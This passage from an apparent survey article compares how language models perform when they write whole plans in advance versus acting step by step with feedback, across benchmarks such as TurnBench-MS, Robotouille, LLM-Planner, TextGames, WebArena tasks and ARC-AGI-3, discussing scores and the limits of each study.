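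| Circuit Decoding | The outputs of several logic circuits, 24 outputs in all | Test 18 inputs, then state every output |

The other two games test different skills. In Word Chaining, two players take turns adding words to a chain. In this benchmark's version of Twenty Questions, the model chooses the secret word and answers the questions, so the game tests consistency and involves no search.

None of the games had a whole-plan condition, but the expected result of one is easy to calculate for Word Guess. A player who goes through the 40 words in a fixed order needs 20.5 guesses on average. Games lasted an average of 2.4 turns with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.9 with GPT-4o. The first two models clearly used the feedback. GPT-4o probably did too, although its average may include games that ended early because of an error.

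Circuit Decoding gives less reason for confidence. The example in the paper has three circuits with eight outputs each, so a fixed list of 16 tests would reveal two of the three circuits completely. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 32.2% on this game, Gemini 2.0 Flash 7.2% and Flash-Lite 4.1%. Badola and colleagues rescale their scores, so we can't compare these figures directly with two circuits out of three. The low scores still suggest that the models either chose their tests badly or drew the wrong conclusions from them.

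Both faults appeared in Movie Recommendation. Flash-Lite once tried to find out whether the user cared about soundtracks by comparing two films that both had high soundtrack scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually compared films that differed mainly in the feature it was testing, and it revised its conclusions when an answer contradicted them.

Badola and colleagues also swapped models before the final turn of this game. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.7% when it made the recommendation after Gemini 2.0 Flash's questions, and Flash scored 75.2% after Pro's questions. Here, a strong model could make up for weaker questions, unlike in the earlier test with GPT-4 and Vicuna. One likely reason is that the game allows only comparisons between listed films, so even a careless question usually reveals something.

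*TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder game of deduction. The player must find a three-digit code made of digits from 1 to 5. Four to six "verifiers" each check one hidden rule, for example that the second digit equals the third. In each round, the player proposes a code, asks up to three verifiers whether it passes, and then either submits a final answer or continues. In the Nightmare version, the verifiers are secretly swapped, so when the player asks one verifier, a different one answers.

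| Player | Classic games won | Nightmare games won |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 81.5% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.0% | 6.7% |
| Average of five people new to the game | 96% | 94.2% |
| Random guessing | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The Nightmare percentages come from only 45 games, so Gemini's lead over o4-mini amounts to three games. The gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

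Models gained little from feedback when they didn't reason about it. GPT-4.1 won 5.2% of Classic games when it gave only its choices and 63.0% when it also wrote out its reasoning at each step.

The researchers then compared the models' stated conclusions about each verifier with the true rules. After a model's first wrong conclusion about a verifier, the error persisted in 53% of cases for o4-mini and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini won 13% of the games in which an error persisted and 95% of those with no error or a corrected one. Some of this difference must come from the games' difficulty, since harder games cause more errors and more defeats. The persistence figures may also be too high, because they include cases in which the model never mentioned the verifier's rule again, as happened after 72% of Gemini's first errors.

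Even so, the result points to a limit of stepwise prompting. After a wrong move in a maze, the next grid shows the player in the wrong cell, but no observation directly shows that the model has a wrong belief about a hidden rule. The model discovers the mistake only if it notices that a later answer contradicts the belief.

### Cooking and household tasks

Some simulated household tasks allow a more direct comparison between fixed plans and step-by-step action. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tests models in a simulated kitchen. In 100 problems, the model makes sandwiches and burgers from ingredients that are already cooked. Another 100 problems include food that takes time to cook, so it is more efficient to do other steps while waiting. A run succeeds if it reaches the goal in at most 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

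In two of the methods, the model wrote the whole plan in a single response. It wrote the plan directly in one, and in the other it also wrote its reasoning and the expected state before each action. The stepwise method was a version of ReAct that kept only the previous step's reasoning and action in the prompt. The table shows success rates on the problems without cooking times.

| Model | Whole plan | Whole plan with reasoning | One action at a time |
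|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 10% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that closed-loop agents are superior, but only GPT-4o's results clearly support this. GPT-4o mini did about as well when it wrote a whole plan with reasoning as when it acted step by step. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much worse step by step because it pursued the goal of the worked example in its prompt. On the problems with cooking times, GPT-4o solved 11% step by step and 1% when it planned everything in advance, whether or not the plan included reasoning. None of the other three models in the table solved more than 1% of these problems with any method.

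GPT-4o's advantage doesn't come from hidden information either, because in the problems without cooking times, the first prompt describes the kitchen and the actions have predictable results. The stepwise prompts tracked the state for GPT-4o, as they do in a maze. They also listed the valid actions at every step, while GPT-4o had only the list for the starting position when it wrote a whole plan.

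A follow-up experiment added a change that no plan could predict. In six kinds of problem that involve cutting, a cut ingredient could become whole again once per run, with a probability of 33%. Acting one step at a time, GPT-4o solved 28 of the 60 problems without this change but only 5 with it. It usually failed even though it received the new state after every action and so, unlike a fixed plan, had a way to notice the change. It succeeded when the ingredient changed back immediately, so that it could just keep cutting.

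Feedback didn't prevent loops in the kitchen either. In one run, the model needed to cook a chicken, but every stove was occupied. It kept picking up a piece of bread from one stove and putting it back on the same stove to free its hands. The run used a version of the test that repeated the kitchen's rules before every action.

Earlier, *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on tasks where some facts were hidden at the start. The tasks came from ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks that take about 50 actions each. GPT-3 wrote a list of subgoals, such as finding a potato and picking it up, and a separate program turned each subgoal into movements. In the static condition, GPT-3 wrote this list once. In the dynamic condition, it wrote a new list when an action failed or too much time passed, using a prompt that included the objects the robot had seen so far. For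 example, if the robot had failed to find a potato but had seen a fridge, the new plan could be to look in the fridge.

In unfamiliar rooms, re-planning raised the success rate from 11.58% to 13.41% when GPT-3 received only the goal, and from 15.83% to 16.42% when it also received step-by-step instructions written by people. The instructions already contain much of what the robot would otherwise have to discover, which may explain the smaller gain.

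The static plan fixed only the subgoals, and the program that controlled the movements still took in observations of the room and could search for objects, so neither condition was strictly whole-plan prompting. That program also limited how much a better plan could help. On a validation set, 28.7% of GPT-3's static plans matched the reference plan exactly, but the robot completed only 11.1% of the tasks.

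*LoTa-Bench* (2024) includes a baseline in which the model chose one skill at a time, but its prompt never reported whether earlier actions had succeeded. The extra calls gave the model no new information, so the baseline worked like writing the whole plan at once. Adding an error message after each failure, such as one saying that an object was out of sight inside a container, improved the results of LLaMA 2 70B on ALFRED but not those of the smaller LLaMA 2 13B.

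### Complete answers with feedback from a grader

A model can also submit a complete answer, learn what is wrong with it and submit another, as in Valmeekam and colleagues' test with faulty plans. *TextGames* (Hudi, Winata and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight kinds of word, number and grid puzzles. A program checked each answer and explained any errors, and the model had up to three attempts. The table shows the share of hard puzzles solved.

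| Model and puzzles | After 1 answer | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, single-line answers | 45.1% | 69.5% | 78.0% |
| o3-mini, grids and lists | 20.6% | 40.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, single-line answers | 5.1% | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grids and lists | 0.9% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

The first prompt contains all the rules of these puzzles, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing new from the feedback, though it may still have helped. On the grids and lists, o3-mini's first answers solved 21% of all the puzzles, and its second answers solved 25% of the ones it had failed. Those puzzles should be harder than average, so a retry without feedback would probably have solved fewer of them.

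Llama ran without randomness, so its gains must come from something in the longer prompt, but not necessarily from the grader's explanation of the error. Being told that its first answer was wrong could have been enough to make the model give a different one. A condition in which the grader replied only "incorrect" would show how much the explanations contributed.

In *Robotouille*, GPT-4o similarly restarted failed problems with its own notes on why the first attempt had failed. This raised its success on problems with cooking times from 11% to 17%, though here too the extra attempt alone may account for part of the gain.

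### More actions or more reasoning

A model with a limited number of tokens can use them to reason longer before each action or to take more actions. If the fact it needs is on a web page it hasn't opened, it can't get that fact by reasoning longer. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) gives the example of booking a hotel, where an agent that reasons at length about one hotel may miss a better one that it would have found by browsing.

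They tested this with Gemma 3 12B on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The model could take up to 30 steps per task, and its baseline success rate was 23.8%. Shen and colleagues then spent additional tokens in three ways:

- When the model declared that it had finished, the prompt told it to think again, and it could then take further actions.
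- Before each action, the prompt told the model up to four times to keep reasoning.
- At each step, the model proposed three, five or seven actions, and the program took the most common one.

The first method raised the success rate to at least 28%. Longer reasoning levelled off at about 26%, and voting helped least, although it used the most tokens. The model changed its decision about 25% of the time after a final check, but changed its action only 15% of the time after longer reasoning.

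These differences are small for a test of this size, since an increase from 23.8% to 28% is about three tasks out of 62. The first method also mixes the two uses of compute, because it makes the model reconsider as well as act. In one printed example, the model had only displayed an address that the task required it to change, and it then corrected this mistake. More careful reasoning could also have corrected this misreading of the instructions. Too many checks made the model change correct answers to wrong ones.

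Shen and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, gradually raising the number of steps it could take. The trained model beat the untrained one by 9% on WebVoyager, another set of web tasks, and by 8% on WebArena. It learned to start new searches and turn back on complex tasks, and to take direct routes on simple ones. Both parts of the study tested only stepwise prompting, so the results don't show whether it works better than having the model write all its clicks in advance.

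### Games with unstated rules

Each game in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player is not given the rules or the goal, and has to learn by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The player therefore cannot write a complete plan for the first level at the start, except by luck. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles.

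The benchmark's designers distinguish between exploration, in which the player learns how the game works, and execution, in which the player carries out a strategy. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score counts the actions used for both and compares them with those of people playing for the first time. If a person needs h actions for level l and the model needs a, the level earns (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15. The score for a game with L levels is then

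Σ l · min(1.15, (h / a)²) / (1 + 2 + … + L),

where the sum in the numerator covers only the levels that the model completes. The score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight.

This formula penalises wasted actions heavily. In a game with six levels, a model that completes every level with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. A model that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. The score does not count reasoning between actions, so it favours models that think for a long time and take few actions. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, counted tokens in their comparison.

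Results improved quickly during 2026 and depended heavily on what the model could remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol with one setting that kept its reasoning from earlier turns and another that compacted the history as it grew. With these settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

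In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games the organisers reserve for their own tests, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the organisers' standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A model that completed every level could get this score by using about 26% more actions than a person. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% with a provider adapter, a different connection between game and model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter and 72.56% for the winner of a separate competition for open-source systems that run offline.

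The strongest models can therefore learn the rules of an unfamiliar game of this kind about as efficiently as a person. This is a large change from the models of 2025, which often failed to use the answers they received in TurnBench. If the adapter preserves reasoning as OpenAI's July settings did, memory may explain much of GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gain. A single screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't show what the player has learned about its rules, so a model that loses its history may need more actions to rediscover them.

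The published scores don't separate exploration from execution. Later levels carry more weight and reuse mechanics the player has already seen, so a large part of the score may depend on planning with known rules. For that part, writing a whole plan at once could work as well as choosing one move at a time. A direct test would let a model explore until it could state the rules correctly, then compare how well it completes the next level with each method.
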